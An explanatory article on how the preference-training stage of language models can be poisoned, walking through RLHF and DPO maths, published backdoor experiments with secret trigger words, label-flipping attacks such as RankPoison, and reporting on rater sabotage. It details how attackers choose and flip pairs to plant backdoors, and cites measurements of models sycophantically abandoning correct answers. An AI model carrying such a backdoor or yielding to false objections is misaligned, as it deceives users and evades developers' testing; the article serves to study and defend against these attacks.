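# When the preference-training stage of an AI model is compromised

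## How preference training works and where it can be altered

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Part of this further training is the preference stage, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgements to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or good sense about risk. The judgements come from paid workers, users or other AI models, and pass through several pieces of software before they affect the model. Anyone who can interfere with the judgements or the software may be able to change how the finished model behaves.

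Researchers first tried preference training on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then used it to train InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Most later recipes are variations on theirs, and developers still commonly use this stage. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, lists example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning as the three usual ingredients of training after the web-text phase. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model from November 2026 that went through a short round of preference training before reinforcement learning.

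### From web text to a preference pair

Pretraining on web text teaches a model to continue documents. If someone asks a model that has had only this training how to keep a pot of basil alive on a windowsill, it may answer, or it may add three more questions of the kind people post on gardening forums, since that is also a plausible continuation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, to make those answers more probable. SFT minimizes the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ over the examples, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Ouyang and colleagues used answers that hired workers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, the model answers the basil question, though some of its answers are better than others.

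The developers have the model produce two answers to the same prompt. One is to water the plant when the top of the soil feels dry and to pinch off the flower buds. The other is to give it a full glass of water every day regardless of how the soil feels, which will probably drown it. A rater marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's marks make up one preference pair.

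Real projects collect pairs in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers compares each one with every other, which gives 36 pairs. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is quite good for a task like this. But honest people still differ on roughly a quarter of the pairs, so one deliberately wrong label can pass for a difference of taste.

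### From pairs to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates far more answers during training than people could read, so the developers first train a reward model to stand in for the raters. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually make it from a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer.

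To fit the scores to the raters' choices they use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The loss, meaning the quantity that training makes small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("l" for loser). The reward model, whose parameters are $\phi$, gives an answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the difference between the two answers' scores into the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

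Suppose the reward model currently gives 2.0 to the dry-soil advice and 0.5 to the daily glass of water. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability is 0.82, and the loss on this pair is about 0.20. If someone swaps the two labels, the difference becomes −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to one minus that probability, so the swapped pair has about four and a half times as much effect as the original. The formula can't distinguish a malicious label from a correction that the reward model badly needs.

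Next the policy practises. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

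The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ means that the answer $y$ is sampled from the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to produce some answer, the penalty lowers the reward for that answer by about $2.3\,\beta$ points. Developers use this penalty because the reward model was trained on answers like the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable for very different text. The penalty measures only distance from the starting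 model, regardless of how that model behaves.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). The objective above has an exact best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward. Written the other way round, this expresses the reward through the policy:

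$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$ and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and there remains a loss that a developer can compute from the policy and its frozen copy:

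$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the policy divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over all the preference pairs. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and the push is stronger the more wrongly the policy currently orders the two. At the first step the policy and its copy are identical, so every pair has the same weight. Later the unaltered pairs lose weight as the policy learns them, while a swapped pair that contradicts them gains weight. A bad label changes the policy directly in DPO, whereas in PPO it must first change the reward model.

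### Six points of entry

Preference training starts with a set of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had raters write the first batch, but took most of their prompts from customers trying out early models on an OpenAI web page, with a cap of 200 per user. Open projects draw on public collections. The Allen Institute for AI documented its full training process in *Olmo 3* (2025). The chat version of that model used about 260,000 prompts in its preference stage, from more than twenty sources, including some 30,000 from a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Users, raters and the people who maintain public datasets therefore all have some control over the prompts.

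The answers may come from the policy itself, whose habits then shape the pairs, or from other companies' models. For nearly half of Olmo 3's pairs, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote the chosen answer and a very small one from the same family wrote the rejected answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured a side effect of this. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 factual questions that it could answer, then objected to its correct replies. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after DPO.

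There was no attacker, and the data looked harmless. Only 11 of the pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed an answer giving in to a false objection. But the large Qwen3 model was 22.5 times as prone to giving in as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on pairs from these two, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Whoever picks the models that write the answers can evidently change a behaviour that no single pair shows.

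Labels are the obvious target. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a set-up in which the rater writes the prompt and picks the winner, but the model writes both answers. Even with this limited control, a malicious rater can plant a secret trigger word. A company that trains on its users' feedback lets the public do some of the labelling, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines this route of attack. Developers also use AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winners in about half of Olmo 3's pairs. In most of the rest, the stronger model's answer was chosen automatically, without a judge.

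The developer's staff normally control the reward model, and someone who can replace its file can change every score it gives. DPO has no such file. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt, can also work without a reward model if a fixed rule supplies the scores, such as whether a sum is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO with such scores as essentially robust to poisoned preferences, because it uses no outside labels. This seems right for tasks with checkable answers. However, the Olmo 3 team built its own algorithm on GRPO and included scores from a language-model judge, which brings outside judgments back into training.

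Training software reads the pairs, computes the loss and calls the reward model. The developer's engineers write some of it and take the rest from outside packages. Someone who controls this code can make it treat every $y_l$ as $y_w$ without changing the dataset, so inspecting the data would not reveal the attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a public model repository can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

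The last component is the starting model, which an earlier team or an outside vendor may have supplied. It usually serves as the first version of the policy, the reference in the drift penalty, and the base from which the reward model is trained. If the starting model already has a planted behaviour, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from that behaviour.

### What corruption does to the model

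Poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Olmo 3's greater readiness to give up correct answers was accidental, so it doesn't count as poisoning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and developers usually notice because its scores on standard performance measures drop. Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few inputs that the attacker selected. In a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a bias on one subject. For example, a model might give sensible advice about houseplants in general but always recommend one company's fertiliser. A tester would find this bias by asking about fertiliser, but might otherwise miss it.

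A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. The trigger also makes the attacker's job easier during training. Preference pairs with swapped labels on ordinary prompts conflict with honest pairs on similar prompts, and may have little effect. If the swapped pairs all contain a trigger that the honest ones lack, the model can fit both.

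Researchers who experiment with backdoors often report a poisoning rate, which is the share of a dataset that the attacker has altered. The rate means little unless the reader knows which dataset it refers to. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, trained their SFT models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and they gave their SFT poisoning rate as a share of the refusals. A rate of 2% therefore means 90 altered examples, which is less than 0.4% of the whole SFT dataset.

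The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. To test a backdoor, experimenters measure this rate with the trigger added to each prompt and again without it. If the rate is 75% with the trigger and 1% without, the backdoor works and would be hard to spot. At 75% and 70%, the model misbehaves almost as often without the trigger, which would be easy to notice. Rates from different experiments are only roughly comparable because researchers identify the behaviour in different ways. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves, whereas other researchers use a scoring model.

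### Jailbreaks and later fine-tuning

A jailbreak can produce the same harmful answer as a backdoor. It is an input that gets an uncompromised model to break its safety rules without changing the model's parameters. The attacker has to search for wording that exploits a weakness left by training. A backdoor is a weakness that someone added deliberately, and anyone who knows the trigger can use it without searching. Developers can counter a jailbreak by filtering inputs or by training the model to refuse that kind of request, but they cannot filter for a backdoor trigger they don't know.

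In harmful fine-tuning, a customer or anyone who has downloaded the model trains it further after alignment is finished, which weakens its refusals. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that innocent fine-tuning for a specialised field can also do this, because it rewards completing the task but not staying safe. In both cases, a sound version of the model still exists, and the developer can run the same safety tests on both versions to see what changed. If the preference stage itself is compromised, the model the developer would use as the standard for comparison has already been altered.

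## A paid rater plants a secret trigger word

Rando and Tramèr, two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, ran the experiment that much later work on poisoned preferences builds on. They wanted to know how much harm a dishonest rater could do with only the ordinary tools of the job. Their hypothetical rater wants a backdoor that works like an administrator's password. Anyone who adds the secret word to the end of a request, on any subject, would get the harmful answer the model would normally refuse to give. Most earlier backdoors in language models were narrower, such as those that made a model write negatively about one person or company.

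### What the rater controls

The job in the experiment is the one Anthropic gave its raters for an early assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers wrote a message to the model, saw two answers and picked one, typically about four times in a conversation. For the harmlessness data, the workers had to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then pick the more harmful answer. The finished dataset lists the other answer as chosen. Rando and Tramèr point out that because all the workers write harmful prompts, a search for such prompts won't distinguish an attacker's poisoned ones from the rest.

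The attacker ends some prompts with the trigger and, on those prompts only, labels the harmful answer as the better one. The attacker can do nothing else, because the model writes both answers and the reward model does the scoring once PPO begins. The attack also works only if the developer reuses the rater's prompts to train the policy, as Anthropic did. With fresh prompts, the policy would not be trained on the trigger.

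Anthropic's checks would probably not have caught a rater who planted a trigger word. At one point roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues judged the workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. They later found that the workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

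Collecting new ratings would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr altered Anthropic's published dataset. They took a random share of its roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs, added the trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They used this data to train Meta's publicly released Llama-2 models with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters. Each model first went through SFT on data that also contained the poisoned examples.

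### Reversing the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested the reward models on about 2,200 pairs kept out of training, once with the original prompts and once with the trigger added to every prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the safer answer gets the higher score.

| Share of harmlessness pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
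| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A rate of 0.5% is 212 pairs. (The paper's text once misprints this as 0.05%, but 10% of the same dataset is 4,253 pairs.) Those 212 pairs lowered the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%, meaning the harmful answer now scored higher on most of the test pairs. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at 74.5%, so a developer running the usual test would have seen nothing wrong.

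A reward model with 74% accuracy would score 26% if it reversed every judgment. The 7B model reached 28.2% with 5% poisoning, so the attacker had little to gain by poisoning more of the data.

Which pairs the attacker altered made little difference. Rando and Tramèr tried one attacker who chose the pairs with the widest gap between the safe and the harmful answer, and another who altered only conversations about murder. Both did somewhat worse than random selection when they altered 0.5% of the pairs, and somewhat better when they altered 3%. Six other triggers of very different kinds worked about as well as the first, so a list of suspicious words would probably not stop the attack.

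### Why so few pairs are enough

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a tiny share of the data can have this effect. Take all the pairs with a certain kind of prompt, and let $p$ be the share of labels that favour the safer answer. Training makes the loss on these pairs as small as possible when the predicted probability equals $p$, in other words when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, where $\Delta$ is the safer answer's score minus the harmful answer's. Solving for the gap gives

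$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The unpoisoned reward models matched the labels roughly 75% of the time. If honest raters agree on the safer answer at that same rate, the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

If an attacker swaps 5% of all the labels at random, the share favouring the safer answer becomes $0.95\times0.75+0.05\times0.25=0.725$, and the gap shrinks to 0.97. The reward model still puts the answers in the right order. If the attacker instead swaps the same number of labels, but only on prompts that contain the trigger, and swaps every label in that group, the share there falls to 0.25 and the gap becomes $\ln(1/3)$, or −1.10. For all other prompts the gap remains 1.10.

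More generally, swapping a fraction $f$ of the labels in a group changes the share from $p$ to $p-f(2p-1)$, which falls below one half when $f$ exceeds one half. The attacker therefore has to swap the labels on a majority of the pairs that contain the trigger, however small a part of the dataset those pairs are. This is easy with an invented word, because no honest rater will type it, so the attacker controls every pair that contains it.

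The calculation assumes that the reward model has enough examples to learn the rule fully. Judging by the table, it learned the rule only partly from 212 examples and almost fully from about 2,100. However, the simulated attacker is rather clumsy, because swapping a label that one of Anthropic's workers got wrong rewards the safer answer. A real rater who marked the harmful answer as better 95% of the time would push the gap toward −2.94.

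### The policy is harder to corrupt

Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr used the 7B reward models to train policies of both sizes with PPO. They then collected answers to 224 random prompts from the test set, with and without the trigger. An unpoisoned reward model scored the answers after the trigger was deleted from the prompt, so any difference in score had to come from the answer.

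In both the 7B and 13B policies, the backdoor appeared when 5% of the harmlessness pairs (about 2,100) were poisoned, and it became stronger at 10%. Answers to prompts without the trigger kept their good scores throughout. The trigger had no effect on a policy trained without poisoned data, so the word was not a jailbreak on its own.

They got the backdoor to work with 3% poisoning in two ways. The first was to run PPO over the prompts twice, which worked less well than 5% and a single pass, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts in total. The second was to poison only the conversations about murder, which produced a backdoor that worked well for murder but carried over poorly to other harmful subjects.

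Rando and Tramèr published the spread of the scores rather than an attack success rate, so 5% is the point where the two sets of scores visibly separate. The same researchers poison much more of the data when they want a dependable backdoor. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five Llama-2 models, each trained with 25% of its data poisoned. The models' answers had average safety scores between 1.9 and 3.3 without the trigger, and between −5.1 and −12.1 with it.

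The main reason the policy resists poisoning is probably that it must generate the harmful answers itself. Each poisoned pair used to train a reward model already contains a harmful answer and a label that raises its score, whereas PPO can only reinforce answers the policy writes. If the policy initially gives harmful answers to 1% of triggered prompts, answering 212 such prompts once each will produce about two harmful answers in the whole run, and answering 2,100 will produce about 21. Each harmful answer that earns a high score makes the next more likely. Meanwhile, the policy also trains on some 40,000 prompts without the trigger, for which safe answers earn the high scores, and the drift penalty holds it close to the starting model.

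Rando and Tramèr similarly write that more poison makes the reward model more confident in its reversed scores and gives the policy more triggered prompts to explore. They also suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to handle disagreement among raters. This second idea is less convincing, because the raters' noisy labels go into the reward model, which was the easy part to corrupt.

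Some of the difference between the reward model and the policy may come from how each was measured. A reward model's accuracy drops as soon as the harmful answer scores slightly higher than the safe one. Rando and Tramèr tested the policy with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. If poisoning raised the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to 30%, greedy decoding might still produce the safe answer each time. A test that sampled many answers per prompt might have found traces of the backdoor at poisoning rates below 5%.

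There is also some doubt about how much of the effect came from the preference data alone. Rando and Tramèr say they poisoned the SFT data only for simplicity, and that the attack works without this. But Sanderson and colleagues got almost no harmful answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model when they left the SFT data clean and poisoned 5% of the pairs for the reward model and PPO. An attack on DPO, where labels act on the policy directly, probably needs less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, cites a backdoor that required poisoning only 0.5% of the preference data.

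PPO does seem to have helped the attacker in one respect. When Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models with SFT alone, on datasets with the same 5% and 10% poisoning rates, the trigger did not work on unfamiliar prompts, but after PPO it did, including on topics the poisoned examples had not covered. They attribute this to PPO's capacity to generalise, which also lets developers teach safe behaviour in general from a limited number of examples.

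### Changing only the labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, raised two objections to this kind of attack. Raters can usually only rank answers, not edit prompts, and a strange word that keeps turning up in the data is easy to notice. The attacker in their experiments changes only the labels, with the less dramatic goal of making the model's answers longer. Companies commonly charge for language models by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers cost more, and safety tests are unlikely to flag them.

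Their method, RankPoison, selects which labels to swap. It starts with the pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one. From these it keeps a quarter of the dataset, choosing near-ties, pairs whose two answers get almost the same safety score from an unpoisoned reward model. It then swaps the labels on the near-ties with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset. Reversing a near-tie does little damage to what the reward model learns about safety, but every swapped pair now favours the longer answer. This works like the reward-gap example, with length in place of a trigger.

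Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7B model from Meta's first LLaMA series, using a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs with harmlessness labels. After PPO, the poisoned model's answers averaged 85.6 tokens, compared with 63.1 for the same model trained on clean data. The poisoned model gave the longer answer on 73.1% of test prompts. When they instead swapped the same number of labels at random, again among pairs where the shorter answer had won, answers averaged 73.5 tokens and were longer on 57.1% of prompts.

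The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only slightly, from 69.9% to 69.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves safety, which is mostly fair. However, an automatic moderation model judged 9.9% of the poisoned model's answers harmful, up from 7.4%, an increase that a careful tester might question. Random swaps raised the figure further, to 13.7%.

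The results held up reasonably well in other settings. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, which Rando and Tramèr had used, RankPoison lengthened the average answer from 42.3 to 55.1 tokens, while random swaps had no effect on length. Wang and colleagues also used the method to favour exclamation marks, which appeared in 76.3% of the poisoned model's responses and 1.7% of the clean model's. An attacker with enough labels can evidently push a model towards almost any feature that varies between answers.

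The method worked less well as a backdoor. Wang and colleagues altered only questions containing the word "How", hoping to lengthen the answers to those questions alone. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 70.2% of "How" questions, but the effect leaked into other prompts, 54.4% of which also got longer answers. An everyday word looks innocent, but honest raters also label many "How" questions, so the attacker doesn't control all the labels for that group.

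Here too, small amounts of poisoned data did not work. Swapping 1% of the labels did not make the answers longer, and the attack needed at least 3%. A second pass of PPO made the attack stronger, as it had for Rando and Tramèr. Wang and colleagues also noticed that a badly corrupted reward model does not guarantee a badly corrupted policy. They trained reward models for one, two and three passes over the data. The one trained for a single pass favoured long answers most often but led to the shortest answers after PPO.

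RankPoison is limited as a threat because the attacker has to search the whole dataset for the best pairs, and ordinary raters see only their own work. A more likely attacker is someone at a company that supplies the data, or a maintainer of a public dataset. Such a person would not need the developer's reward model to find the near-ties. When Wang and colleagues used a public moderation model for this step, the answers were slightly longer still, at 90.8 tokens.

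### Raters at work in 2026

Reporting from September 2026 lets us compare these imagined attackers with real raters. Cox (2026) found in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that the contractors summarise what the user was trying to do and score several versions of the reply from one to seven.

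These contractors do not write the prompts. Rando and Tramèr mention in a footnote that having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers would make the process more robust. Project Lily separates these roles, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for doing so. To plant an invented word there, a rater would need an accomplice to use it in ChatGPT conversations, and those conversations, out of an enormous number, would then have to reach the rater's own queue. The rater could still attack through labels alone, but could not choose the most useful pairs from the whole dataset the way Wang and colleagues did.

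The danger from individual raters depends a good deal on how widely a company spreads the work. In a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) cites an internal document according to which some projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. If 10,000 people did equal amounts of work, each would supply 0.01% of the labels, and it would take 500 of them together to reach 5%. Rando and Tramèr call 5% likely impractical. But when 20 people supply 80% of the data, as they once did at Anthropic, the average share is 4%, and two of them could reach 5%. A contracting firm that provides a large part of the workforce, or someone who has broken into its systems, could control far more labels than any one rater.

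The contractors Cox interviewed described a more mundane problem, in which people hired to provide human judgement were getting chatbots to do it and being dismissed for it. One contractor said that this happened all the time. Mercor, a company that recruits such workers, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. According to the internal documents and the contractors, reviewers check other people's work for signs such as repetitive wording, characteristic punctuation and suspiciously quick completion. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which one document calls unreliable. Reviewers can spot chatbot prose this way, but a rater who wrote honest-looking comments at a normal speed and gave backward scores would show none of these signs, so checking the labels themselves requires other methods.

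Raters' use of chatbots could distort training even if nobody intends harm. When people judge independently, many of their mistakes partly cancel out. If a large number of raters copy the verdicts of the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A shared preference for long answers, for example, could have much the same effect as Wang and colleagues' swapped labels.

One contractor in Cox's second article, who had trained models for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes picking the worst one on purpose, as sabotage. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives the end of the quotation: "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". So Rando and Tramèr's starting assumption that a paid rater wants to damage the model is realistic. But the contractor's admission isn't evidence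 of a planted backdoor. Nobody in either of Cox's articles describes a trigger or an attempt to make a model misbehave on command.

The contractor also doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. The reward-gap calculation supports this when no trigger concentrates the bad labels, because the other raters' labels mostly outweigh them. If one rater in twenty always picked the worse answer, the gap would fall from 1.10 to 0.91, and if that rater chose at random, it would fall only to 1.03.

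## Flipped preference pairs in direct preference optimization

In DPO, a wrong label affects the policy directly because there is no separate reward model. This is a reason to expect DPO to be easier to poison than PPO, though the experimental evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### What one flipped pair does

Training changes the policy's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For the DPO loss, Rafailov and colleagues show that this direction is

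$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The margin, $m=\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)$, measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ scales each pair's effect on the parameters.

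At the first step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so $m=0$ and $\sigma(-m)=0.5$ for the two answers about basil. With $\beta=0.1$, the strength is 0.05. A correctly labeled pair pushes the probability of the dry-soil advice up and that of the daily glass of water down. A flipped pair, whose labels an attacker has swapped, pushes them in the opposite directions with the same strength.

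Now suppose that training on other honest pairs about watering has made every token of the dry-soil advice 22% more probable. If each answer is 50 tokens long, the whole dry-soil answer is now about 20,000 times more probable. If the daily-glass answer has become less probable by the same factor, the honest pair has a margin of about 2 and pushes with strength $0.1\times\sigma(-2)=0.012$. The flipped pair has a margin of about −2 and pushes with strength $0.1\times\sigma(2)=0.088$, so it takes about seven honest pairs to offset it.

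When labels conflict, DPO settles at the same margin as a reward model. When only the flipped pairs contain the trigger, no labels conflict, and the margin keeps moving in the attacker's favour until training ends. The developer sets $\beta$, and a lower value lets every label, flipped or not, move the policy further. To reach a margin of 1.10, the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities must change by 11 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2.2 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

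### Choosing which pairs to flip

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with DPO. They used the same harmlessness pairs and three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Google's Gemma and a model from Mistral. They also tried a second kind of attack, in which they flipped labels without adding a trigger.

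They also compared ways of selecting which pairs to flip. The most successful was to train a policy on the clean data, then flip the pairs with the largest margins, where that policy most strongly favored the response originally labeled as better. Selecting pairs by gradient direction worked better than random selection but worse than selecting by margin. Spreading the large-margin pairs over a wider range of subjects did not improve the results.

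Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the backdoor by having an unpoisoned reward model score answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. The table shows how much the trigger lowered the score after five training passes over the data. The Mistral and Gemma figures come from a longer version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025).

| Share of harmlessness pairs poisoned | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
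|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Flipping 212 random pairs, or 0.5% of the pairs, had almost no effect on any of the models, but flipping 212 selected pairs had a clear effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that 0.5% is enough to poison DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%.

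This reading is generous, because on Mistral and Gemma, flipping a selected 0.5% of pairs had only about half the effect of flipping 4% at random. The two attacks were closer on Llama 2. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5, and after five passes over the data the averages for the two attacks were 3.42 and 3.43. After two passes, however, the model with 212 selected pairs averaged 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. The table better supports the more modest claim that flipping a selected 1% of pairs does roughly as much damage as flipping 4% at random, and rather more on Mistral.

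Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists efficient attacks because it learns in two stages, first a reward model and then a policy, whereas DPO learns in one. However, the 4% figure for PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr's random pairs, so it differs from the 0.5% figure for DPO in both the algorithm and how the pairs were selected. The longer version of the paper makes a fairer comparison by using random pairs for both algorithms, and finds that DPO and PPO need about the same amount of poisoned data, 4% to 5%. Removing the reward model evidently does not make DPO easier to poison with random pairs.

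Careful selection of pairs may help an attacker against DPO but not against PPO. Rando and Tramèr gained little by choosing the pairs with the widest gap between the safe and the harmful answer, but 212 random pairs had already badly corrupted their reward model, which left little for selection to improve. A proper test would train PPO policies on a small number of selected pairs and see how they behave.

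An ordinary rater could not carry out the selective attack, because it requires the whole dataset and a policy trained on a clean copy of it. That policy is preferably built from the developer's own starting model, since the most useful pairs to flip differ between models. Of the most useful 0.5% of pairs for each model, Mistral and Gemma shared only 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

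Without a trigger, the attack had to flip far more of the data. Flipping a carefully selected 25% of the pairs did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%. When half the labels are flipped at random, the dataset contains no overall preference between safe and harmful answers, so the attack mostly erased the safety training without reversing it.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the flipped pairs by removing the 10% of the data with the highest loss, on the theory that wrong labels would produce high loss. This missed most of them. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the flipped pairs chosen by margin, probably because the model had learned the backdoor so well, but it didn't work for pairs chosen at random.

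### Two attacks on 22 models

Those experiments covered three models of similar size. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT on clean data and then DPO on poisoned pairs. In both attacks, the trigger was a short everyday question at the end of the prompt.

The first attack, content injection, makes the model bring up a particular name or topic, as a covert advertiser or political campaign might want. Fu and colleagues used Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration. They altered 3% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's full helpfulness and harmlessness collection. In each altered pair, a small OpenAI model rewrote the chosen answer to include the name or topic, and the labels stayed the same. Because the attack requires editing the answers, a company that supplies the data could carry it out, but a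 rater who can only pick between two finished answers could not.

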